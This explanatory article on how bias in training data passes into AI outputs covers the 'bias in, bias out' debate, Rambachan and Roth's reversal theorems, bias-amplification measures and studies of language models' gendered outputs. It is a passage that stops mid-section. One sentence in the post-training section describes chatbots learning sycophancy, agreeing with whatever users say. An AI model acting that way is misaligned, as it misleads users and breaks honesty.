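# How bias in training data reaches AI outputs and users' attitudes

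## What "bias in, bias out" claims

"Bias in, bias out" is the principle that an AI system trained on prejudiced or one-sided material will produce prejudiced or one-sided results. Most current AI systems learn patterns from training data, such as text, images or recorded decisions, rather than following rules written by a programmer. People produced most of that data, so it contains their prejudices. Those who invoke the principle often also claim that people who use a biased system will absorb its bias.

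Together, the two claims describe a path from society to data, from data to model, from model to output and from output to user. The word "nurse" illustrates this path. Most nurses are women, and many people regard nursing as women's work. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) points out that in large collections of English text, "nurse" appears far more often in sentences with "she" or "her". A language model, a program that learns to predict text, picks up this association, which then appears in its output. *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, a study of how language models divide up parental duties, reports that when Ghosh and Caliskan asked ChatGPT to replace gender-neutral pronouns with "he" or "she", it tended to link doctors with men and nurses with women. A boy who reads enough sentences like these might conclude that nursing is not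 for him.

That last step is a guess. Whether ChatGPT's sentence is slanted, whether the training text made it so, and whether the boy changes his mind are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, found that the rise of images online makes gender bias significantly worse, so training data may be more biased than the society it comes from.

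### Where the phrase comes from

The older saying is "garbage in, garbage out". The earliest example in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) is an Indiana newspaper report of 10 November 1957 about the US Army's computer staff. One of them, William Mellin, explained that a sloppily programmed problem gets an incorrect answer because the machine "can't think for itself". By 1961 a Virginia paper was using the phrase for bad information rather than bad programming, as people do now. In December of that year a reader of the Los Angeles Times complained that data-processing people had coined the word to defend themselves, when a proper system ought to have controls on its results. The complaint still applies, because people who choose the data can still use it as an excuse.

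Academic work on bias in computer systems took shape in the 1990s. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, highlights a 1996 paper by Friedman and Nissenbaum, who distinguished bias that already exists in society, bias that technical constraints create, and bias that emerges in use. It also cites Barocas and Selbst's 2016 analysis of how design decisions and definitions of data can perpetuate discrimination. The slogan in its present form, *Bias In, Bias Out*, is the title of a 2019 Yale Law Journal article by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson.

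Mayson was writing about criminal justice software that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica had reported that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased against black people. Critics wanted to remove inputs that correlate with race, adjust the scores until the groups came out equal, or give up the software altogether. Mayson thought that all of these proposals missed the source of the problem. She argued that prediction assumes the future will repeat the past unless something intervenes, so a predictor looks for traits that went together with some event in past records. If the event happened more often to black people in those records, an accurate predictor will forecast that it will happen more often to black people in future, and a racially unequal past will "necessarily produce racially unequal outputs". Hiding race from the software does not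 help, because other facts that go with the event will carry the same pattern. Returning to human judgement does not help either, because a judge who guesses at a defendant's dangerousness is also projecting the past forward, but less precisely.

### Bad records and accurate records of an unequal world

On this account, it matters a great deal which event the software predicts. Nobody has a full record of who committed which crimes, so most risk tools predict arrest instead, which is a poor substitute. Mayson cites FBI figures showing that in 2017 police cleared only 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences by arrest. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, yet police have arrested black people for it much more often, so a model trained on marijuana arrests learns from data that misrepresent who uses the drug.

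Other data record an unequal world accurately. People in the upper ranks of finance, who are disproportionately white men, commit a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime, so even a perfect record of such crimes would show a racial gap. Mayson stresses that this kind of gap reflects unequal access in a divided society and is not evidence of innate propensity.

The two problems call for different remedies. If the data misrecord the world, developers can look for a better measure, and if there is none, they should not make the prediction. If the data are accurate, altering them makes the prediction less accurate, so Mayson would rather change the response, for example by offering support to people at high risk instead of detaining them. She concedes that it is sometimes impossible to tell which problem is present, because that requires knowing the true rate of offending.

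*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) reports a similar proposal by Mitchell and colleagues, who use "statistical bias" for a gap between the data and the world as it is, and "societal bias" for a gap between the world as it is and the world as it should be. The paper objects that measuring societal bias requires someone to say what the world should be like, which takes moral philosophy. The nurse example has the same problem. If text pairs "nurse" with "she" more often than the share of women in the profession warrants, the text misrepresents the profession. If the proportions match, whether to call the text biased depends on what one thinks of a profession in which most workers are women.

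Real cases can mix the two. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped England's A-level exams, which decide university places, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades. It tied pupils' grades to their school's earlier results, which limited the grades that strong pupils at weak schools could get. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call this limit a technical bias in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. After a public outcry, officials removed it by raising marks towards teachers' predictions, but the unequal schooling that had produced the earlier results remained.

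### What counts as bias

People who argue about biased AI often mean different things by "bias". *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a bias is a deviation from some standard, and that writers tend not to state the standard. It cites a review by Ghosh and Wilson, who found that 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of bias.

In statistics, bias is a kind of error. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) defines it as the difference between a model's prediction and the truth. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is biased in this sense, even though it treats no one unfairly. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) suggests that the idea that bias is bad in statistics may have begun with the statistician Ronald Fisher, who used the word for an estimate's deviation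 from the true value.

In law and ethics the word usually means unequal treatment of groups. Friedman and Nissenbaum had in mind computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Resnik tries to put this in mathematical form. Take the probabilities that a system assigns to its possible outputs *o* when it uses everything in an input *a*. Then take the probabilities it would assign if the input lacked whatever it would be wrong to use, such as a person's sex. The distance between the two,

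D( P(*o* | all of *a*) ‖ P(*o* | *a* without the forbidden part) ),

shows how far the system relies on the forbidden information. D here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. (Resnik's printed formula takes the inverse of this distance, which would give the worst score to a system that ignored the forbidden information completely. The distance itself is presumably what he intends.) The formula leaves open which information is forbidden, and Resnik says plainly that this is a question about norms.

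Political slant is even harder to measure, because there is often no true value or protected group to compare against. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderate views are also a political position, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. They still think developers can approximate neutrality, and that some approximations are better than others. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, proposes judging an answer's neutrality by how highly and how equally groups with opposing views approve of it, and tested the idea with 7,434 participants. This standard has the advantage of being measurable, but when a question has a factual answer, the correct reply may please one side far more than the other.

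Comparing texts with each other instead of sorting them into biased and unbiased, as *Differential Bias* (2022) proposes, partly avoids the difficulty. According to the paper, where people draw the line between biased and unbiased argument depends on how strongly they hold their own view, so both sides may call the same text one-sided. An experimenter can likewise show that one model leans further left than another, or that a change in training data moved a model to the right, without saying where the political middle is, which they would have to do to call a single chatbot "left-wing".

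### Can, must and proves

The slogan is also ambiguous about whether biased data *can* bias a model or *must* do so. People often reverse it, taking a biased output as proof that the data were biased.

The "must" version is much harder to establish than the "can" version, because a single exception refutes it, while one clean demonstration is enough to prove the "can" version. Mayson makes a "must" claim when she writes "necessarily", but she is describing accurate prediction of an event that past data show to be unequal. Wachter and colleagues qualify their claim, saying that biased data produce biased outcomes "without intervention". Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call the "must" version folk wisdom and dispute it.

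Resnik defends a "must" version for language models. He compares three statements: a nurse is a healthcare worker, a nurse is likely to wear blue clothing at work, and a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of the meaning of "nurse", while the other two merely happen to be true at present. Guessing someone's job from blue work clothes is harmless, but it is not acceptable to assume at a party that the woman in the dress is the nurse. A language model is trained only to match the probabilities of human text, which don't distinguish between the three kinds of statement, so it learns harmful associations along with useful ones. The argument is persuasive about what a model learns, but less so about what it outputs. Resnik accepts that a model can respond to a direct prompt in less biased or perhaps unbiased ways, but replies that the association may remain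 in the model and affect other outputs.

As for the "proves" version, it has the logic of concluding from a wet street that it has rained. Other things wet streets. The kinds of evidence on the subject bear on these claims quite differently:

| Kind of evidence | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Mathematical analysis | Whether biased data must bias a model |
| Comparison of training data with outputs | Whether the two lean the same way, which fits "can" but leaves room for other causes |
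| Experiments that change the training data | "Can" directly; also "must", if the data are biased and the output is not |
| Audits of deployed chatbots | Whether outputs are slanted; taken alone, nothing about the data |
| Experiments on users | Whether slanted output changes attitudes, whatever caused the slant |
| Studies that follow a bias along the whole path | "Can", together with the effect on people |
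| Observation of ordinary use | Whether effects on people appear outside experiments |

### How a chatbot is made, and where slant gets in

A chatbot begins with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection. The resulting model contains a lot of information but does not yet work as an assistant. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the example that a model fresh from pretraining, when asked "What is the capital of France?", is likely to continue with a question about Germany rather than an answer. Bias can enter at this stage through the choice of text, such as which languages and newspapers developers include and what they filter out.

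Post-training turns this model into a chatbot that answers prompts. Developers first show it prompts paired with good replies, and as few as 1,000 pairs can teach it to follow instructions it has never seen. Human raters then rank several answers to each prompt, typically between four and nine. Developers train a second model to predict the raters' preferences and adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. Raters tend to like agreeable answers, so chatbots learn to agree with whatever the user has said, which is called sycophancy. Developers also write rules for good answers, and as Timoneda notes, this means deciding which political questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. The example replies and the ratings are also training data. Counting them as such could save the "proves" version of the claim, but "biased data" might then mean the preferences of a few raters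 rather than the prejudices of the internet.

The later layers involve no learning. A system prompt, which the developer places before every conversation, can instruct the model on how to handle politics. Filters can block a question or alter an answer. Web search adds new documents when the user asks a question, and these can increase or reduce bias. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) measured bias before and after giving models retrieved documents. The pretraining of Meta's Llama-3-8B was the same throughout, but one score for bias about political ideologies fell from 10.82 to 7.54 when the documents came from Wikipedia, while one for religion rose from 3.15 to 9.32. With general web text as the source, the religion score did not change.

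Companies disclose only part of this process. Timoneda concludes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given political behaviour, which is the practical argument against inferring what is in the training data from the output.

### How researchers measure attitudes

The last step in the path is the user's attitude, meaning their evaluation of an issue, a group or an institution. Researchers can't observe attitudes directly, so they ask about them. Respondents might rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, or their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign some participants to talk to a slanted chatbot and others to a balanced one or none. The groups then differ at the outset only by chance, so the difference between their average answers afterwards estimates the slanted chatbot's effect. Many researchers also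 ask beforehand, which makes small changes easier to detect but may alert participants to the study's purpose.

Scales differ from study to study, so a shift of four points means little by itself. Cohen's d puts results on a common footing:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose the chatbot group averages 54 on a 100-point scale, the comparison group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 20. Then d is 4/20, or 0.2. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random member of the chatbot group has about a 56% chance of scoring above a random member of the other group. The chance would be 50% if there were no effect, and about 71% if d were 0.8.

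The same four points would give a d of 0.4 if the standard deviation were 10, so a study of like-minded people can report a larger d than a study of the general public for the same change of opinion. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, and with enough participants even an effect as small as a d of 0.02 will be significant. A small effect can still matter if it applies to millions of people before a close vote. It matters less if it disappears within a week, and a questionnaire that participants fill in five minutes after the chat cannot show whether it lasts.

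## When biased data produce inherited, reversed or amplified bias

Training a model on biased data can reverse the bias. The economists Rambachan and Roth imagined police officers who search pedestrians for contraband and need less reason to search a black person than a white one. They proved that a model trained on what these officers find can be more lenient towards black people than a model trained on what fair officers find. They also proved that the model inherits the officers' bias if the developer uses the same searches in a slightly different way.

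### A model of biased searches

In their model, an officer who stops a pedestrian estimates the probability that this person is carrying contraband. Part of the officer's information goes into the police records, such as the person's age and sex and the time and place of the stop. Part of it does not, such as how nervous the person seemed. A search costs the officer an amount c, and finding contraband is worth 1, so a fair officer searches whenever the estimated probability is at least c. A prejudiced officer gets an extra payoff τ (the Greek letter tau) from searching a black person, whatever the search turns up. For black pedestrians the rule is therefore

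search if P(contraband | everything the officer sees) ≥ c − τ,

while for white pedestrians the threshold stays at c. The larger τ is, the less suspicion it takes for the officer to search a black person. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, and have used the idea since Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957).

The developer who later builds a model from the records can know whether a pedestrian was carrying contraband only if an officer searched them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. Banks have the same problem because they find out whether someone repays a loan only if they grant it.

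Suppose the developer trains a model only on people whom officers searched, to predict contraband from race and the other recorded facts. The result is bias reversal, in which, for any given set of recorded facts, the predicted risk for black people falls or stays the same as τ rises, while the predicted risk for white people does not change (Theorem 1).

The proof depends on who ends up in the data. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, fair officers search those whose behaviour seems most suspicious, so the people they search are more likely to be carrying contraband than those they don't. A model that learns only from searches will therefore overestimate the risk for people who weren't searched. Prejudiced officers also search black people who seem less suspicious. More of these people are innocent, so including them lowers the average risk among the black people in the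 data.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of black pedestrians who look identical in the records, half are calm and half are nervous. Contraband is carried by 10% of the calm pedestrians and 40% of the nervous ones, so the rate for the whole group is 25%. In this example, c is 0.30.

Fair officers search only the nervous people and find contraband in 40% of searches. The records don't include nervousness, so the model predicts 40% for everyone in the group, including the calm people. If τ is 0.25, the threshold drops to 0.05, and the officers search everyone and find contraband in 25% of searches, so the model predicts 25%.

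If the police then left the decision to the model and searched anyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%, they would search this whole group using the fair officers' data, but none of it using the prejudiced officers' data. They would search all white pedestrians who behaved the same way, whose predicted risk would still be 40% because officers had searched only the nervous ones.

A milder prejudice would have had no effect. With τ at 0.10, the threshold would be 0.20, which the calm people still wouldn't reach, so the data would not change. This is why, in the theorem, the prediction falls *or stays the same*.

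Rambachan and Roth then consider two other ways of using the records. In Theorem 3, the model predicts whether an officer searched the person. In Theorem 4, it predicts whether an officer searched the person *and* found contraband, which treats everyone officers didn't search as innocent. Both predictions use the whole population, and for black people both rise or stay the same as τ rises, which is bias inheritance. In the example, the results are as follows.

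| What the model predicts | Fair officers | Prejudiced officers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 40% | 25% | Reversal |
| A search, among everyone | 50% | 100% | Inheritance |
| A search that finds contraband, among everyone | 20% | 25% | Inheritance |

The 25% in the last row is the true rate, but the model would still wrongly rank black people as riskier than white people with the same habits. The white people's predicted risk would be only 20%, because fair treatment lets the calm carriers among them go unnoticed.

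The theorems differ in what the prejudice changes. In Theorem 1, it changes only which people are in the data, and the data about each of them are accurate. In Theorems 3 and 4, everyone is in the data, but the prejudice changes the answer the model learns to give. The marijuana arrests that Mayson criticised fit Theorem 4, because a model trained on arrests treats users the police never caught as non-users. Her warning about arrest data is therefore compatible with Theorem 1.

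### Hiring, and the price of leniency

Reversal also occurs when prejudice removes people from the data instead of adding them. Suppose a group of black applicants have similar applications, but half have a 50% chance of doing well in the job and half have an 80% chance. A fair manager who hires anyone above 40% takes them all, and 65% do well. A prejudiced manager who demands 60% from black applicants hires only the stronger half, and 80% do well. A model trained on the performance of the prejudiced manager's employees would overrate black applicants, and a company that followed it would hire more of them.

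Here the model becomes more favourable to the group but less accurate, since the true average is 65%, whereas in the police example it became both more favourable and more accurate. Rambachan and Roth therefore distinguish statistical bias, meaning error, from whom a model favours. They also conclude that if a decision-maker lowers the bar for a group to help it, a model trained on the outcomes could end up biased against that group.

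### The New York simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested the theorems on records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped people on the street and sometimes searched them. The data cover more than four million stops from 2008 to 2013, including over 350,000 searches. The records don't show an officer's τ, so the researchers created different levels of prejudice artificially.

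They kept only the stops of black and non-Hispanic white people that had led to a search, and split these into two parts. With one part they built a model that estimated the chance of contraband from the recorded facts and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". They used these estimates to choose half of the searches in the other part and treat them as if they had never happened. They set different thresholds for black and white people to vary the share of black people among the remaining searches from 80% to 95%. Then they trained new models without the officers' stated reasons, which stood in for information that only the officer has.

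As the simulated prejudice grew, the model that predicted contraband among people searched placed fewer black people in the riskier half of the population. The model that predicted a search and the model that predicted a successful search both placed more of them there. All three results match the theorems, as expected, because the simulated officers follow the rule that the theorems assume. The simulation shows that reversal still occurs in a finite and messy dataset, but it is not evidence that real officers in New York decided this way.

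### What reversal depends on

Reversal needs selective labels, a prejudice that works like a lower or higher threshold, and information that the decision-maker has but the data omit. If the records in the example had noted who was nervous, the model would have learned a risk of 40% for nervous people whether or not the officers were prejudiced.

Reversal still holds if officers make random errors in judging risk, as long as those errors are unrelated to the person's actual behaviour and their distribution meets a technical condition. Other kinds of discrimination might give different results. Rambachan and Roth mention stereotyping and cases where officers read one group's behaviour less accurately than another's.

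The most important condition is probably that outcomes are recorded truthfully. Officers might plant evidence on black people, or ignore what they find on white people. If the prejudiced officers in the example planted contraband on one in five of the innocent people they searched, they would add 15 percentage points to the true 25%. The recorded rate would be 40%, the same as with fair officers, and the leniency would disappear. Rambachan and Roth name mismeasured outcomes as a frequent concern that their analysis leaves out. They also assume that the developer does not correct for the missing people, and their proofs describe the best possible predictor rather than one estimated from a limited sample.

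Leaving race out of the model makes the outcome harder to predict. If the other facts reveal a person's race, the bias reverses as before. Otherwise, the reversal can mainly benefit people outside the group that the prejudice targeted. Suppose the records contain only one fact about each person, and it is true of nearly all white people and very few black people. If it is also true of the additional black people whom prejudiced officers search, those searches, which mostly find nothing illegal, lower the predicted risk for everyone who shares that fact, most of whom are white.

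### How a model can exaggerate its data

A model can also amplify a bias it inherits, so that its outputs are more skewed than its training data. This bias amplification can arise simply because the developer rewards correct answers, even if the developer is unprejudiced.

Suppose that 53% of the labels in a dataset say "yes" and 47% say "no", and that nothing in the inputs helps to tell which is which. A model that always answers "yes" is right 53% of the time. A model that says "yes" at random in 53% of cases is right less often, because

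0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.502.

When the inputs don't help predict the label, the most accurate model turns a 53% majority into a 100% one, and gains less than three percentage points of accuracy by doing so. Glickman and Sharot showed experimentally that noisy labels drive amplification. In most real tasks the inputs do help, so a model can get the clear cases right and will fall back on the majority only in the unclear ones.

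Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave the best-known early measurement. They studied a program that looked at a photograph and named the activity in it and the person carrying it out. For each activity *o* and gender *g* they calculated a bias score

b(*o*, *g*) = (images of *o* with *g*) / (images of *o* with a man or a woman).

A score above 0.5 means that the activity leans towards that gender. Their measure of amplification takes the gender that each activity leans towards, subtracts its score in the training data from its score in the model's predictions, and averages the differences over all activities. In the training data, men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images. In the program's predictions they were the cooks in only 16%. Women's share thus rose from 67% to 84%, an amplification of 0.17. (The paper's abstract gives the figures 33% and 68% for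 cooking, but these are the gaps between women and men before and after.)

Cooking was an extreme case. The average amplification over 212 activities was 0.05, and fewer than half of them showed any amplification. Zhao and colleagues then forced the program to keep its predictions near the proportions in the training data, which reduced the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy.

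### A better measure

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this measure. It uses only the gender that an activity or object leans towards, which is a problem when there are more than two groups. It can also get the direction of a bias wrong. One of Zhao and colleagues' datasets has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of its images with an oven, so the measure classes ovens as male, although men are less common in those images than in the dataset as a whole. When the program associated ovens even more strongly with women, the measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

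The old measure also mixes up two errors. A program may wrongly report a keyboard in an image of a man, or wrongly report a man in an image of a keyboard. In the training data, 70% of the people in images with keyboards were men, and in the predictions 83% were. Wang and Russakovsky showed that the program's mistake was reporting too many men in images of keyboards, since it reported keyboards too rarely in images of men.

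Their corrected measure keeps the two errors apart. In a compact form, it is

BiasAmp = (1 / *N*) × Σ s(*a*, *t*) · Δ(*a*, *t*),

where *a* is a group, *t* is the thing to recognise, and *N* is the number of such pairs. The sign s is +1 if *a* and *t* occur together more often than chance would produce, that is, if P(*a*, *t*) > P(*a*)P(*t*), and −1 if they do not. The difference Δ has two versions:

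- group to task: P(model reports *t* | *a*) − P(*t* | *a*)
- task to group: P(model reports *a* | *t*) − P(*a* | *t*)

Suppose that 75% of the women and 25% of the men in a set of images are painting. A program labels every man correctly but reports that 90% of the women are painting. Women appear painting more often than expected by chance, so their sign is +1, and their Δ is 0.15. The men's Δ is 0, so the average over the two groups is 0.075. If the program had reported that only 60% of the women were painting, the average would have been −0.075, which indicates a dampened bias.

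Wang and Russakovsky also found that the original program predicted a man in 75.6% of images, when only 71.2% contained one. They adjusted the threshold for predicting "man" until the two rates matched. Amplification on the old measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001, so most of the apparent learned prejudice in these predictions came from the choice of threshold.

A system can be unfair without amplifying bias, because a model that perfectly copies an unfair dataset has zero amplification. COMPAS risk scores show almost no amplification on this measure, yet at all realistic cut-offs there is a large racial gap in how often the tool wrongly labels people as high-risk.

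### When amplification occurs

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) investigated what causes amplification by building datasets whose bias they could control. They sorted small images into two classes and inverted the colours of some, creating two artificial groups, inverted and normal. The more images they inverted in one class than in the other, the better an image's group predicted its class.

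The models had nothing to amplify when the data had no bias, but they consistently amplified a partial bias. Amplification generally increased with the bias until the bias was nearly complete, which left little room to amplify it further. The smallest and largest models amplified bias more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suspect that small models rely on whatever is easiest to recognise, while large ones have enough capacity to use the group as an additional clue and become overconfident. Beyond a certain training set size, more data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, perhaps because the models did not learn the bias.

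The clearest result is that models tended to amplify bias when the group was easier to recognise than the class, and to dampen it when the group was harder to recognise. In one experiment by Hall and colleagues, the models had to recognise the object in a picture, and inverted colours marked the group. The colours were easier to recognise than the object, and the models relied on them heavily early in training, so amplification was strongest then. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the models had to recognise the inversion and the object defined the group, the models dampened the bias early in training. In another experiment, the researchers blended a picture that indicated the group with one that indicated the class. The models dampened the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture dominated.

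This suggests that models may also amplify bias when they process text. A first name usually indicates a job applicant's sex, whereas ability is hard to judge from a CV, so a model that sorts applications meets the condition under which Hall and colleagues found amplification. However, they tested only two-way image classification, and they list language modelling among the areas that need further work.

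Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, offer a mathematical account, but of something slightly different. They compare how large a model's errors are for two groups. First they take the gap in error between two separate models, each trained on one group. Then they take the gap that a single model shows when it learns from both groups together. Their measure is

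amplification = (gap with one shared model) / (gap with separate models),

and a value above 1 means that sharing a model has made the inequality worse. If separate models differ by 4 units of error and a shared model differs by 10, the value is 2.5.

The researchers derived this result for ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights. Amplification can occur even if both groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading correlations. In their simulations, models with more parameters than training examples tended to amplify bias, especially with longer training or a weaker penalty. Smaller models tended to reduce the gap between the groups. Training one model on both groups can also reduce the gap. In a test with coloured digits, the researchers gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A single neural network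 was about equally accurate on both colours, because what it learned from the red digits also applied to the green ones.

The theory assumes roughly bell-shaped data and a linear model, so it is at best a rough guide to a chatbot. It also defines bias differently from Zhao and colleagues. A model could have equal error rates for men and women and still describe every nurse as a woman.

### What carries over to language models

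Reversal requires an outcome that is separate from the human decision, like the contraband in the officer's search. Pretraining has no such outcome, because predicting what people wrote is more like predicting whether the officer will search than what the search will find. This suggests that Theorem 3 is the closest match and that pretraining should pass bias on. Reversal might appear if a company further trained a language model on the job performance of the people it had hired. Rambachan and Roth's simulation, however, used logistic regression, which is far simpler than a language model.

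The argument that accuracy favours the majority does not apply to pretraining either. Developers score a language model by how much probability it gave to the word that actually came next. In the example with 53% "yes", a model scores best by giving "yes" a probability of 53%, and exaggerating the majority makes its score worse.

Amplification can come back when the program turns these probabilities into words. A setting called temperature controls this step. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0 the program always picks the most probable word. For the 53% example, this gives:

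| Temperature | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 77% |
| close to 0 | 100% |

When a company uses a language model to accept or reject applications and sets the temperature to 0 to keep its answers consistent, the model is therefore in the same situation as the image classifiers.

How much this matters in longer texts is less clear. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations. Women made up 78.6% of the protagonists at temperature 1 and 81.7% when the model always picked the most probable word. The overall increase is small, but it could hide larger changes within occupations, some towards women and others towards men.

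Che and colleagues found much stronger effects in their main subject, a newer kind of program called a diffusion language model. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. At each step, one such model, LLaDA, draws a candidate word for every blank and keeps the candidates with the highest probabilities. If it draws "she" where "he" was more probable, it will often discard the word and draw again later, which gives the majority option extra chances to be chosen. They estimate that this multiplies the odds in favour of the majority by about 2.3, which would reduce a minority option's probability from 40% to 22%.

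Before LLaDA wrote anything, it gave a 66% probability to the manager in a story being a woman. In the finished stories, only 21% of managers were women. Favouring the majority cannot explain this, since the initial probabilities favoured women. Che and colleagues traced the reversal to LLaDA filling in the words it is most confident about first. These words tended to create a context that suited a man before the first pronoun appeared. Filling in more words at each step increased the skew towards men. In occupations where the model's initial probabilities were balanced, the share of men rose from 55% with one word per step to 80% with four.

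Across all 60 occupations, they fitted a line relating the model's initial probabilities to the stories. Its slope was 1.80, where 1 means a faithful copy and anything higher means amplification. Part of the excess came from using a temperature of 0.5, but the slope fell by 0.28 when they changed one line of code so that the choice of which blanks to fill no longer depended on the words drawn. The training data and the model stayed the same, so anyone who compared only the data with the stories would have wrongly attributed amplification caused by the sampling method to the model.

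Whether a model's outputs count as amplifying bias depends on what they are compared with. Wang and Russakovsky applied their measure to a language model that filled in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Unlike the question of whether a photograph contains an oven, a missing pronoun has no correct answer. For the same outputs, amplification was 0.137 relative to an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, and −0.125 relative to US labour statistics.

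For *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues asked four chat models for more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral made every worker the same sex, GPT-4 did so for 99% of workers, and Gemini for 89%. This resembles the classifier that always outputs "yes". Yet in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the models chose the sex that is in the minority in the real workforce, usually women. All four made most chefs women, although only 23% of American chefs are. Post-training may have pushed the models towards women in such jobs, as van der Linden and colleagues suspect. But the study can't show whether the models exaggerated patterns in their training data, because it compared the profiles with labour statistics instead.

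The language model OLMo 3 allows a more direct comparison because its training data are public. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia and Hoyle (2026) prompted it to write about people in various occupations without specifying their sex. Except in heavily male occupations, the model wrote about women at a higher rate than their share of the US workforce. The example replies used in post-training contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, which Gadhia and Hoyle consider too little to explain the effects they saw. The result could reflect amplification, but it could also reflect an influence from the pretraining text or the ratings.

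*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that language models typically exaggerate the biases in their training data and add new ones, such as a preference for text written by other language models. The claim about new biases is easier to support, since models could hardly have learned to prefer AI text from text written before such models existed. Showing that a model is more biased than people doesn't establish that it exaggerates the bias in its training data, because the data may also be more biased than people are.

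Small exaggerations could also accumulate if models learn from each other's output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on about 28,000 human biographies. They then had it complete biographies from their opening words and trained it on the results, repeating this process for five rounds. To measure bias, they asked the model to pick each person's occupation from two options and calculated a score that grows with the gap between its accuracy for men and for women. After one round, the score rose from 13.18 to 15.84, while the model's result on a general knowledge test hardly changed. After five rounds, the score was 19.38, and the knowledge result had dropped from 42% to 32%.

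The score did not keep rising when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. It peaked at 18.82 in the second round and was back at 13.45 by the fifth, when the model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test. The model had only half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and each round completely replaced the previous training texts. Such loops also reduce the quality of a model's output, and earlier research found that keeping enough human text in the training data can prevent this decline. Doing so may also limit the growth of bias.

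## Comparing what is in the training data with what the model says

When a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can measure the same bias in the data and in the model's outputs and check how closely the two match, without training a model themselves. Few developers publish their training data, so most of this research concerns a handful of open models, such as the language models OLMo and Pythia and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

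### From word associations to matched counts

Early evidence came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post about this research, describes them as points in a 300-dimensional space, where words with similar meanings lie close together. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapted the Implicit Association Test to embeddings that a standard program had learned from web text. The human test measures how quickly people respond to pairs of ideas. Embeddings have no response times, so the researchers used the closeness of words instead.

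Their test, as *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains, needs two sets of target words, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word *w* gets a score:

association(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to the pleasant words − average similarity of *w* to the unpleasant words.

The test then compares the scores of the two target sets. The embeddings reproduced human biases, from a harmless preference for flowers over insects to prejudices about race and gender. The draft's title said that such word meanings "necessarily contain human biases", but the later title dropped "necessarily".

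Caliskan and colleagues compared bias in word embeddings with bias in people, but did not separately measure bias in the training text. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presented a method for tracing an embedding's bias to its sources. Later researchers measured bias in the data and in the outputs separately, then compared the two.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, did this for OLMo 7B, whose pretraining text, Dolma, is public. Dolma is far too large to read in full, so they drew a sample of 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations. They counted how often words such as "he" and "she" appeared in the same sentence as the occupation, which gave each occupation a percentage of women. They then had OLMo write more than three million short texts about people in these occupations, from openings that didn't mention gender, and kept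 the texts that contained words for only one gender. Finally, they correlated the two sets of percentages using Pearson's coefficient:

*r* = covariance of *x* and *y* / (standard deviation of *x* × standard deviation of *y*).

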